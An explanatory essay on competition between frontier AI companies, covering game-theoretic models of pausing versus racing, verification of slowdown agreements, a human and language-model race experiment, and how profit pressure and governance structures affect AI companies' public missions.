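Holding back helps more if safety improves in the meantime. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each company can change its speed at any time, and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, the amount of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. The companies cannot change *g*.

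There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard can grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because the leader's existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

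A company's profit rises at a proportional rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at a rate β with each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the most profitable moment to pause and wait. When the companies are level, they race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed *g*. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting would be worse for them than racing.

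#### When pacing pays

Suppose the companies are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace forever, each company's expected future profit, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)),

where *r* is the yearly rate at which it discounts the future. If both race forever, the multiple is

*R* = 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the changing hazard the companies actually face. Pacing pays at least as well as racing when *P* ≥ *R*, which simplifies to

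λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth when the companies all race instead of pacing. Racing is faster by 1 − *g*, and each unit of joint progress raises profit by α − β.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *g* is 0.5, α is 1.1, β is 1 and *r* is 0.2, with time in years. A company that raced for a year while its rival stood still would triple its profit, and the rival would lose nearly two-thirds of its own. When both race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year, compared with about 5 percent when both pace. Pacing is therefore worth more than racing once the effective hazard exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. With a hazard of 0.1, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profit and racing is worth 5 times.

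#### When companies would actually pace

The condition *P* ≥ *R* compares what the companies get if both pace with what they get if both race, but it does not establish which they will do. To determine that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Pacing is an equilibrium when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). This is the same as the payoff condition because a company that races alone can always do at least as well as it would in a joint race, so no company would keep pacing if it did worse than in a joint race.

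Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ > (1 − *g*)α. Above this higher cutoff, a leading company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. By slowing down, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. The loss from its rival's progress, β, doesn't affect the cutoff because the rival races either way.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
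|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.05 a year | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.55 a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.55 a year | Pacing only |

In the first region, even the threat of retaliation cannot sustain permanent pacing, because both companies prefer to race. In the last region, the companies hold back without any threat, but a hazard of 0.55 means about a 42 percent chance of disaster each year, so few people would want to rely on companies becoming careful at that point.

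In the middle region, as in the assurance game, both companies would be better off if both paced, but each would race if it expected the other to. The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so the region is widest in markets where companies most damage each other's profits. In those markets, expectations and promises can matter across a wide range of risks. A grim trigger can work in the middle region because racing is a believable response to a rival that races.

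Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this region in which a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader loses about 1.5 percent of the value it would have had by racing all along. Their formulas imply that it would gain about 7 percent if the rival started holding back too. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance of that is more than about 17 percent. The exact numbers depend on the example, but they show that a company can rationally move first without being confident that its rival will follow.

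Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and the upper one from 0.55 to 0.22. Pacing companies speed up when safety advances faster, but only as fast as the threshold rises.

If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leading company may never find it worthwhile to stop and wait. An agreement that would work today could therefore fail after another year or two of racing.

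The model also assumes that the companies agree on the hazard. In the invented example, a company that put the hazard at 0.03 would expect more profit from racing, while a rival that put it at 0.1 would prefer to pace. The rival's threat to race would not change the first company's mind, since that company wants a race anyway. The rival would need evidence about the danger, or help from someone who could change the payoffs.

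### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis as a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it. A company that secretly races can therefore build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead if the rival then races too.

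When the hazard is moderate, companies keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the invented example with a hazard of 0.1, the formulas give a maximum lag of about seven months. If the hazard were 0.06, just above the level at which pacing is worthwhile at all, the maximum would be about seven weeks. Above the upper cutoff, the lag doesn't matter because companies would pace whatever their rivals did.

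A company can shorten the lag by letting outsiders see its progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which assesses frontier models. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Besides helping to find dangerous behaviour, this could reassure rivals that Anthropic was not secretly racing, although Anthropic would not learn from it what those rivals were doing.

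Companies may also be unable to restart after stopping, for example because their staff and investors have left. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two such companies. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the profit from continuing after the other has stopped. Even without an agreement or threats, either can safely stop first, because the other will notice and then want to stop too.

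If rival companies learn about each other's decisions only after a delay, each would rather the other stop first. If the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until a disaster happens, which is certain in the model if neither stops. With faster monitoring, they do stop, though somewhat later than they would with perfect information.

Trust matters too, because a company may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, even two rational companies race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, they are very unlikely to race forever.

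At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can make companies less likely to stop. Each company loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring removes this problem because a company that stops can count on its rival to respond promptly. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore fail to help even where a large one would work.

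### When openness about capabilities backfires

Companies can be open about how fast they are going or how far they have got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study the second kind of openness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They model two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, adding luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which competitors give up safety for speed.

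The parameter *m* measures decisiveness, or how reliably the better performer wins. A side whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety increases the chance of winning by more.

Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when the two sides know each other's capabilities. Such knowledge makes rivals who are far apart more careful but may lead close rivals to cut corners. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little, so the race is safer than if each side knew only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues graph a hostile rivalry in which knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous once *m* passes 6.

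Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. After the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in 1957, American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the contest was close, and the United States gave its own satellite programme a higher priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

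In the model, the danger also rises when the losing side's technology can cause a disaster too. Each side's precautions then protect both, so each relies more on the other to take them. This resembles frontier AI, where several companies run powerful AI systems at once.

These results are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to cheating, so information cannot help enforce an agreement. Companies that want to keep to an agreed speed need to know whether their rivals are doing the same. An outside evaluator could check this without publishing exactly how capable each company's models are. This would be especially useful if companies believed a small lead could decide the race.

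### Conditional promises and how to check them

A conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only if named rivals do the same, protects a company from being left behind. It can even solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma, without either company being patient or generous. If company A can bind itself to copy whatever company B does, B has to choose between a payoff of 3 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race, so B holds back.

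But a conditional promise works only if A can verify what B has done before making its own choice, or at least soon enough to change course. It also needs a penalty to stop A from taking 5 once B has held back. The penalty can be the loss of future cooperation if the game is repeated, but in a one-off game it has to come from an outside source, such as a contract or a regulator.

Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for another to move. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. As Fudenberg and Koh report, he replied, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Two companies can sincerely hold this position and both keep racing, because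 neither has promised to pause first. A common starting date, or a third party that announces when enough companies have joined, would help.

Verification would have to cover more than computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if an agreement limited only computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. These are harder to inspect than the chips in a data centre, which can be counted, because a new training method may exist only in a few researchers' notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and argues that each would still need to be able to check on the other.

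An agreement can also become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities but keep adding computing power. The extra computing power would let a country that cheated advance faster, leaving the other less time to respond. Both would have to spend more and more on monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring cost more than the agreement was worth.

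In Gan's illustrative example, one country starts six months behind. When the pause begins, it would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stayed paused, but after two years it would need less than six. Voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. A verified commitment by both countries to do more safety research extends the original 19 months to between 25 and 26, because it makes the pause more valuable and cheating less attractive.

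Competitors have less time to respond when they are more alike. If the country that was six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Leading AI companies are often only a few months apart, so a pause between them would probably need very fast detection of violations. Limits on adding computing power would also help, because growth in computing power shortens the response time in Gan's model.

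### Watching people race

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told them to act as companies developing a technology. The main regressions include 338 participants from 172 pairs.

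In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned a player more in every round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the players shared if they tied.

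Unsafe choices increased a player's own chance of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings, though only players who won or tied could suffer one. The researchers set the maximum chance at 10, 60 or 90 percent, and a player reached it only by choosing unsafe development in every round. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose it in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

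Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who disliked risk in a separate test would choose safe development more often, but found no significant relationship. They added the 10 percent condition after registering these predictions.

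A further search for patterns in the results showed that players tended to follow their opponents. When the race was level and a player had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe rather than safe. Players who were behind also tended to make more unsafe choices than players who were ahead.

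The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the full analysis, being ahead reduced unsafe choices when both players had just been safe, but the p-value was 0.048, barely below the usual limit of 0.05. It rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each player's first choice. They examined these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm the findings.

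Another possible explanation is that trailing players took more risks because they had less to lose, not because they feared losing. Under the rules, a player who finished behind could not suffer a setback, so unsafe choices exposed a trailing player to one only if they led to a win or a tie. Under other conditions, a state that is behind may be cautious. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the weaker state is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

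#### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human average. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

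People and models with similar averages could behave very differently. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it barely helped predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. The opponent's last move was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, which made unsafe choices less than half as often as people did. People differed widely from one another, while most of the models repeated a few patterns.

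The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a model's character from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are therefore weak evidence about any stable attitude to risk in the models, and no evidence about how the companies that made them would behave.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. A model could therefore give sensible-looking answers without keeping track of the race.

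#### From players to companies

The human experiment suggests that people may copy a rival's unsafe choices even without pressure from investors or managers. It also shows that letting players see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk is not enough to guarantee restraint. Researchers could change one rule at a time in the laboratory, for example by letting randomly chosen pairs make binding promises, and see whether those pairs took fewer risks. Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in this way.

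We cannot infer from the experiment how often AI companies would cut corners. A company's decision involves boards, lawyers, safety staff and investors, and may take months to carry out. Companies can also talk to each other, build reputations and ask governments for rules. The members of every pair in the experiment competed with each other for the same prize, so the results do not show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group that developed the technology without a rival.

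The biggest difference is that a setback in the experiment affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also ruin the competitors of the company that caused it. A game in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would better test whether fear of a shared loss makes rivals hold back.

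## What happens to a public mission when an organisation must also earn money?

The models of races and restraint treat each company as a single decision-maker with fixed values. In a real company, founders, directors, investors and employees may want different things, and the people in those positions change. Rivals who hope to rely on a company's public mission therefore need to know how years of earning money will affect it.

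### Promises that buyers cannot check

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published what became the leading economic explanation of why nonprofit businesses exist. In some markets, buyers cannot tell good service from bad, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A family choosing a nursing home cannot see how the staff treat residents at night, so a for-profit owner could cut the night shift and keep the savings. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to pay that surplus to the people who control it. Those people have less to gain from cheating, which gives buyers a reason to trust the nonprofit.

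Hansmann's argument seems to apply to AI companies in one respect, since outsiders cannot easily judge the safety of an AI model either. However, his mechanism depends on customers choosing a provider they trust, and an AI company's customers are only a tiny fraction of the people a catastrophe would harm. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that contract failure fits donors much better than customers. A donor who pays for a stranger's meal abroad cannot see whether the stranger ate it. The public is in a similar position with an AI company's work on catastrophic risk, except that a disappointed donor can stop giving.

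Most frontier developers also lack the constraint that Hansmann's theory depends on, a ban on distributing profits to the people who control the organisation. A public benefit corporation can pay dividends, and its staff can grow rich from its shares. The legal form allows directors to give up profit for the mission, but it doesn't remove the financial incentive to favour profit.

Even a complete ban on distributing profits might not protect a public mission. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofit managers also gain from poor quality, because it takes less effort, and that customers who cannot judge quality cannot tell which nonprofits are trustworthy. An AI nonprofit could have other reasons to hurry, such as scientific prestige or a conviction that its rivals would misuse the technology.

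Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, are more optimistic about missions. They point out that nonprofits control successful breweries, furniture makers and sweet manufacturers, whose customers can easily judge the product, so trust cannot fully explain nonprofit control. In their theory, a purpose partly substitutes for shareholders by giving managers a goal, motivating employees and making the organisation more stable. If they are right, a mission can help a company compete. However, it may motivate people to build a good product without making them willing to delay it.

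### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A company can lose its mission through the way it pays people, even if its leaders have not given it up. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses for good test scores feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. An AI company has a similar problem if it can measure its revenue every week but not how much safer its models have become.

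Suppose an employee divides effort between revenue and safety, does some safety work without extra pay, and does not mind an uncertain income. The company can pay a bonus only for revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of revenue work then reduces to

bonus = *R* − *kS*.

Here *R* is the value to the company of one more unit of revenue work, *S* is the value to the company of one more unit of safety work, and *k* is the amount of safety work the employee drops for each extra unit of revenue work.

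If *R* is $100, *S* is $150 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is $25, although the revenue work brings in $100. If *k* is 0.8, the formula gives −$20, so the company should not reward revenue at all. If revenue work makes safety work easier, *k* is negative and the bonus should exceed $100. That might be true of training a model to follow instructions reliably, but it is hardly true of a test that can only delay a release.

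*S* depends on whose losses the company counts. If safety work is worth $150 to the world but the company counts only $10 of that, its best bonus with a *k* of 0.5 rises from $25 to $95. A company that takes its mission seriously should therefore reward revenue more weakly than a rival that cares only about profit. Outsiders could use a company's pay scheme to help judge how seriously it takes its mission, since pay is easier to inspect than a chief executive's sincerity.

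Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who divides time between a measurable task and one that is vital but impossible to measure. They prove that if the worker has no preference between the two, and time spent on one comes directly out of the other, the best contract is a fixed wage. On a fixed wage, the worker will put in a normal week and divide it as instructed, but any bonus for the measurable task, however small, will lead them to spend the whole week on it. Real employees do have preferences, and someone who cares about safety would need a larger bonus before neglecting it. Hiring such people is one way for a company to protect its mission while still rewarding sales.

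An organisation can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easiest tasks to measure to one person, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to someone else. An AI company could apply this by paying its safety staff fixed salaries and letting them block a release. But if those staff also hold shares, they are still rewarded for revenue, because their shares gain value when the product sells.

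Some business practice fits the theory. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food franchisees typically kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while the managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants usually received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager chasing a bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to the chain and is hard to measure. They were fitting a model to known facts, so this is weaker support than a prediction tested on new data.

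### How shareholders can lose a mission they believe in

Mission drift is the gradual loss of an organisation's public purpose under commercial pressure. It can happen when the owners care more about money than they admit. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, show that it can also happen when most owners sincerely want the company to behave well, a process they call "amoral drift".

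In their example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 worth of pollution. The clean choice is better for society, by $100 to $90. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean choice when

100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must be above 5/6. Suppose most shareholders pass this test, so the company is clean and its shares are worth $100 in total.

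A bidder who cares only about money now offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the whole company at $120. It announces that once in control, it will force any remaining shareholders to sell at a valuation of $110. Each shareholder owns so little that their decision will almost certainly not affect the result, so none of them feels responsible for it. A shareholder who sells gets $120 instead of $110 if the bid succeeds, and can buy back in at $100 if it fails. Everyone therefore sells, including people who would have voted against the bid, and the bidder makes $30 by turning the company dirty.

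A public-spirited bidder would lose $50 by reversing this process, because it would have to pay $150 for the dirty company, which would be worth only $100 once cleaned up. Takeovers therefore push companies towards profit, whatever their shareholders would choose in a vote.

The result depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. According to an article on ProMarket, it holds for shareholders who judge an action by its consequences, because one small sale has almost no effect. Shareholders who followed Kant's rule, and acted only as they would want everyone to act, would refuse to sell.

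American law has also weakened the takeover route since the 1980s. Courts have made it very hard for a bidder to threaten shareholders who hold out with a much lower price, and common takeover defences in effect force the bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues anyway. They think this is because many directors mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

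Hart and Zingales find problems with most of the ways a founder could keep a company from polluting. Keeping special voting shares concentrates power in one person. Letting like-minded directors choose their own successors makes it hard to remove incompetent managers. A mission written into the company's charter, as in a benefit corporation, may be too vague for a court to enforce. Hart and Zingales prefer to let shareholders vote on major policies, because voting favours neither side. But a vote protects the mission only if enough shareholders share it, and in their example even a shareholder who gives the damage four-fifths of its full weight would vote for pollution.

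### When employees and suppliers become investors

Hart and Zingales had companies with many small shareholders in mind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, applies their idea to OpenAI and Anthropic when both were still private. It argues that the two companies shielded their boards from ordinary investors but not from "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees and suppliers who also own a share of future profits.

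A frontier developer cannot operate without its researchers or its computing power, so the people who provide them have more leverage than shareholders, who can sell or complain. Researchers can easily find other jobs, and their shares may be very valuable. Sales of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. The chapter suggests that the researchers and Microsoft together forced OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman after it dismissed him in 2023.

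The chapter describes this account as partly speculative. Employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board was wrong about the mission, and their threat to leave is consistent with either motive. Employees whose skills are scarce can also push a company towards safety. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about AI safety founded Anthropic, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on recruits who prefer responsible employers.

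One remedy would be to give employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. The multitask problem applies here too, because someone has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from the mission could set easy targets. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, and a danger might take longer to appear.

A company could instead borrow the money and pay its staff in cash. The chapter describes proposals for bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and for loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. Both would make it expensive for people to push the company away from its mission. But it is difficult to find lenders willing to accept such terms on the scale that AI development requires.

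Anthropic has since registered its shares for public sale, so Hart and Zingales's original concern about small shareholders now applies to it as well.

### What happened to missions in other industries

Microfinance organisations make small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away, and many of them must also make a profit. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two Bolivian pioneers, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes. BancoSol hired some people from banking and others from social work, and the two groups came into serious conflict. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with no attachment to either tradition and trained them in its own way of working, which made the two aims easier to combine. A comparison of two lenders cannot rule out other explanations, but it suggests that hiring and training matter as well as legal structure.

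A broader study, Mersland and Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), followed lenders in many countries over 11 years and found little drift across the industry. It used average loan size as its main measure, because a lender that moves towards richer customers usually makes larger loans. Average loan size did not rise overall, but loans tended to grow where average profits were higher, so lenders did face pressure to drift.

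The evidence from health care is mixed. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved by 1.8 percentage points more at the converted hospitals. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, did not worsen relative to the other hospitals, and the converted hospitals did not treat a smaller share of poor patients.

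Private equity firms buy companies to raise their profits and resell them. Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, estimated that private equity takeovers of nursing homes increased deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11 percent. The homes also cut nursing staff. Most American nursing homes already operated for profit, so the study mainly measures the effect of a stronger profit motive. Together, the two studies suggest that the strength of financial pressure may matter more than whether an organisation is formally a nonprofit.

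Danish companies offer the most encouraging record. Foundations control many of them, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that about 1,400 such foundations account for 5 to 10 percent of Denmark's economic activity and roughly half of its research and development. They also cite Steen Thomsen and Hansmann's finding that foundation-owned companies perform as well as investor-owned ones. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, change managers less often and survive longer. Founders may be more likely to leave already solid companies to foundations, which could explain part of the difference.

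Profit and mission conflict less at these Danish companies than at a frontier AI developer. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research and other good causes. Selling more medicine helps with all of these. The Carlsberg Foundation spends its dividends on basic research. By contrast, a foundation whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity may have to stop a profitable project. The Danish record is good evidence that a company can thrive for decades without ordinary investors in control, but weak evidence that its owners would accept large losses for the public's sake.

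#### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter think the closest precedent for the AI companies is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

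In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, even though the board had said that those sales conflicted with its mission.

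Most critics worry that people appointed to guard a mission will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission. They think this happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They count only three companies that have ever had such guardians. One is Anthropic, whose investors can remove the guardians with a large enough majority.

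Three companies are too few to show how often such arrangements fail, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. The Ben & Jerry's case can also be read differently. The board could announce a decision but lacked the operational control to carry it out, so its failure may show the danger of giving guardians too little power. On either reading, Unilever could learn little from 20 quiet years about what the board would do in a crisis.

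### Would a mission make a company a better partner?

A company's mission can survive without helping rivals coordinate with it. Suppose company A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that company B's mission will last, and that B has an 80 percent chance of holding back if it lasts and a 10 percent chance if it fades. A should then expect B to hold back 52 percent of the time. That is enough for A to hold back in the original assurance game, where it needed to be more than one-third sure of B, but not in the version where careless companies lose some customers, where it needed to be more than two-thirds sure. If B's mission were certain to last, the figure would rise to 80 percent, which is enough in both versions.

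But if B's directors believe that A would misuse powerful AI, B might hold back only 20 percent of the time even with its mission intact. A would then race in both games. Keeping investors off B's board would not change that belief, but evidence about A's conduct might.

Competition can also make a company's restraint ineffective, even if the company has kept its mission. In a simple case from Hart and Zingales, two companies sell the same product, and the one using a dirty technology has lower costs. If the other stays clean, it loses the whole market and the damage happens anyway. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society little good, because rivals without guardians would rush to take up any profitable projects those companies abandoned.

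Hart and Zingales find that fierce competition can nevertheless make restraint cheaper for shareholders. Suppose a company can make ten units of a product, at a cost of $4 each with a dirty method or $6 with a clean one. If the price is $10, choosing the clean method reduces its profit from $60 to $40. If competition pushes the price down to $5, the dirty method earns only $10 and the clean one loses money, so a company that refuses to use the dirty method has to close. Its shareholders then give up $10 instead of $20, so more of them will vote against the dirty method. Managers and employees may disagree, because they would lose their jobs. A frontier AI developer that closed would also be unable to coordinate with anyone.

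A very firm mission can even encourage a rival to race. If everyone knows that B's mission forbids it from ever racing, A need not fear retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and can get a payoff of 5 in every period instead of 3. B would be a more effective partner if it promised not to race only as long as A didn't. But if B believes that racing could kill millions of people, A may doubt that B would ever race in response. B could respond to cheating in other ways, such as publishing the evidence or asking a regulator to step in, if these would hurt A enough to deter it.

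## Have the safeguards for the mission held at AI companies?

The founders of the leading AI companies expected commercial pressure to weaken their missions, and most built legal safeguards against it. The strength of a safeguard can be judged by who can use it, what they would lose by using it, and whether they have ever stopped the company from doing something profitable. Most of these safeguards have no public record of stopping anything, and the clearest exception involved two state governments.

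### The race to the top and its critics

The argument for mixing profit with a mission is partly about money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, but its directors soon decided that donations would not pay for what they planned, as Fried and Reiter recount. Safety research can also be expensive, because studying how a very capable model misbehaves requires having such a model, and few organisations can afford to train one. The other part of the argument is Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company's standards.

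Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

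Critics reply that each careful company also adds a competitor. Worry about who would control AI has led people to found several of these companies. In a 2015 email later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if Google did not develop it first. They and others founded OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder could argue that the others would race anyway. That may have been true each time, but founders who wanted to build AI also had a motive to believe it.

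In Gan's model, adding a third company increases the danger slightly more than near-total restraint by one company reduces it. A careful company that joined the race and later almost completely withdrew would therefore not quite undo the harm of joining. To undo it fully, the company would also have to make its rivals safer. The race to the top depends on companies doing this by teaching each other better methods, which Gan's model does not include.

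Anthropic's early history supports both sides. The company had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race (Perrigo, 2024, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*). That decision may have cost Anthropic a great deal of money, so it is good evidence that its leaders meant what they said. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway.

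### OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to help a rival

In 2019, OpenAI moved its staff and business into a new company so that it could take $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors controlled the new company, and OpenAI limited what investors could earn from it. *OpenAI LP* (2019) puts the limit for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI also warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

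OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was designed to matter only if the company became enormously profitable. OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares in 2025, before the company had made any profits for it to limit. The cap had caused few difficulties until then, but it was starting to make raising money harder.

OpenAI made a bolder promise in the *OpenAI Charter* (2018). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. No other public commitment by an AI company addresses the end of a race as directly.

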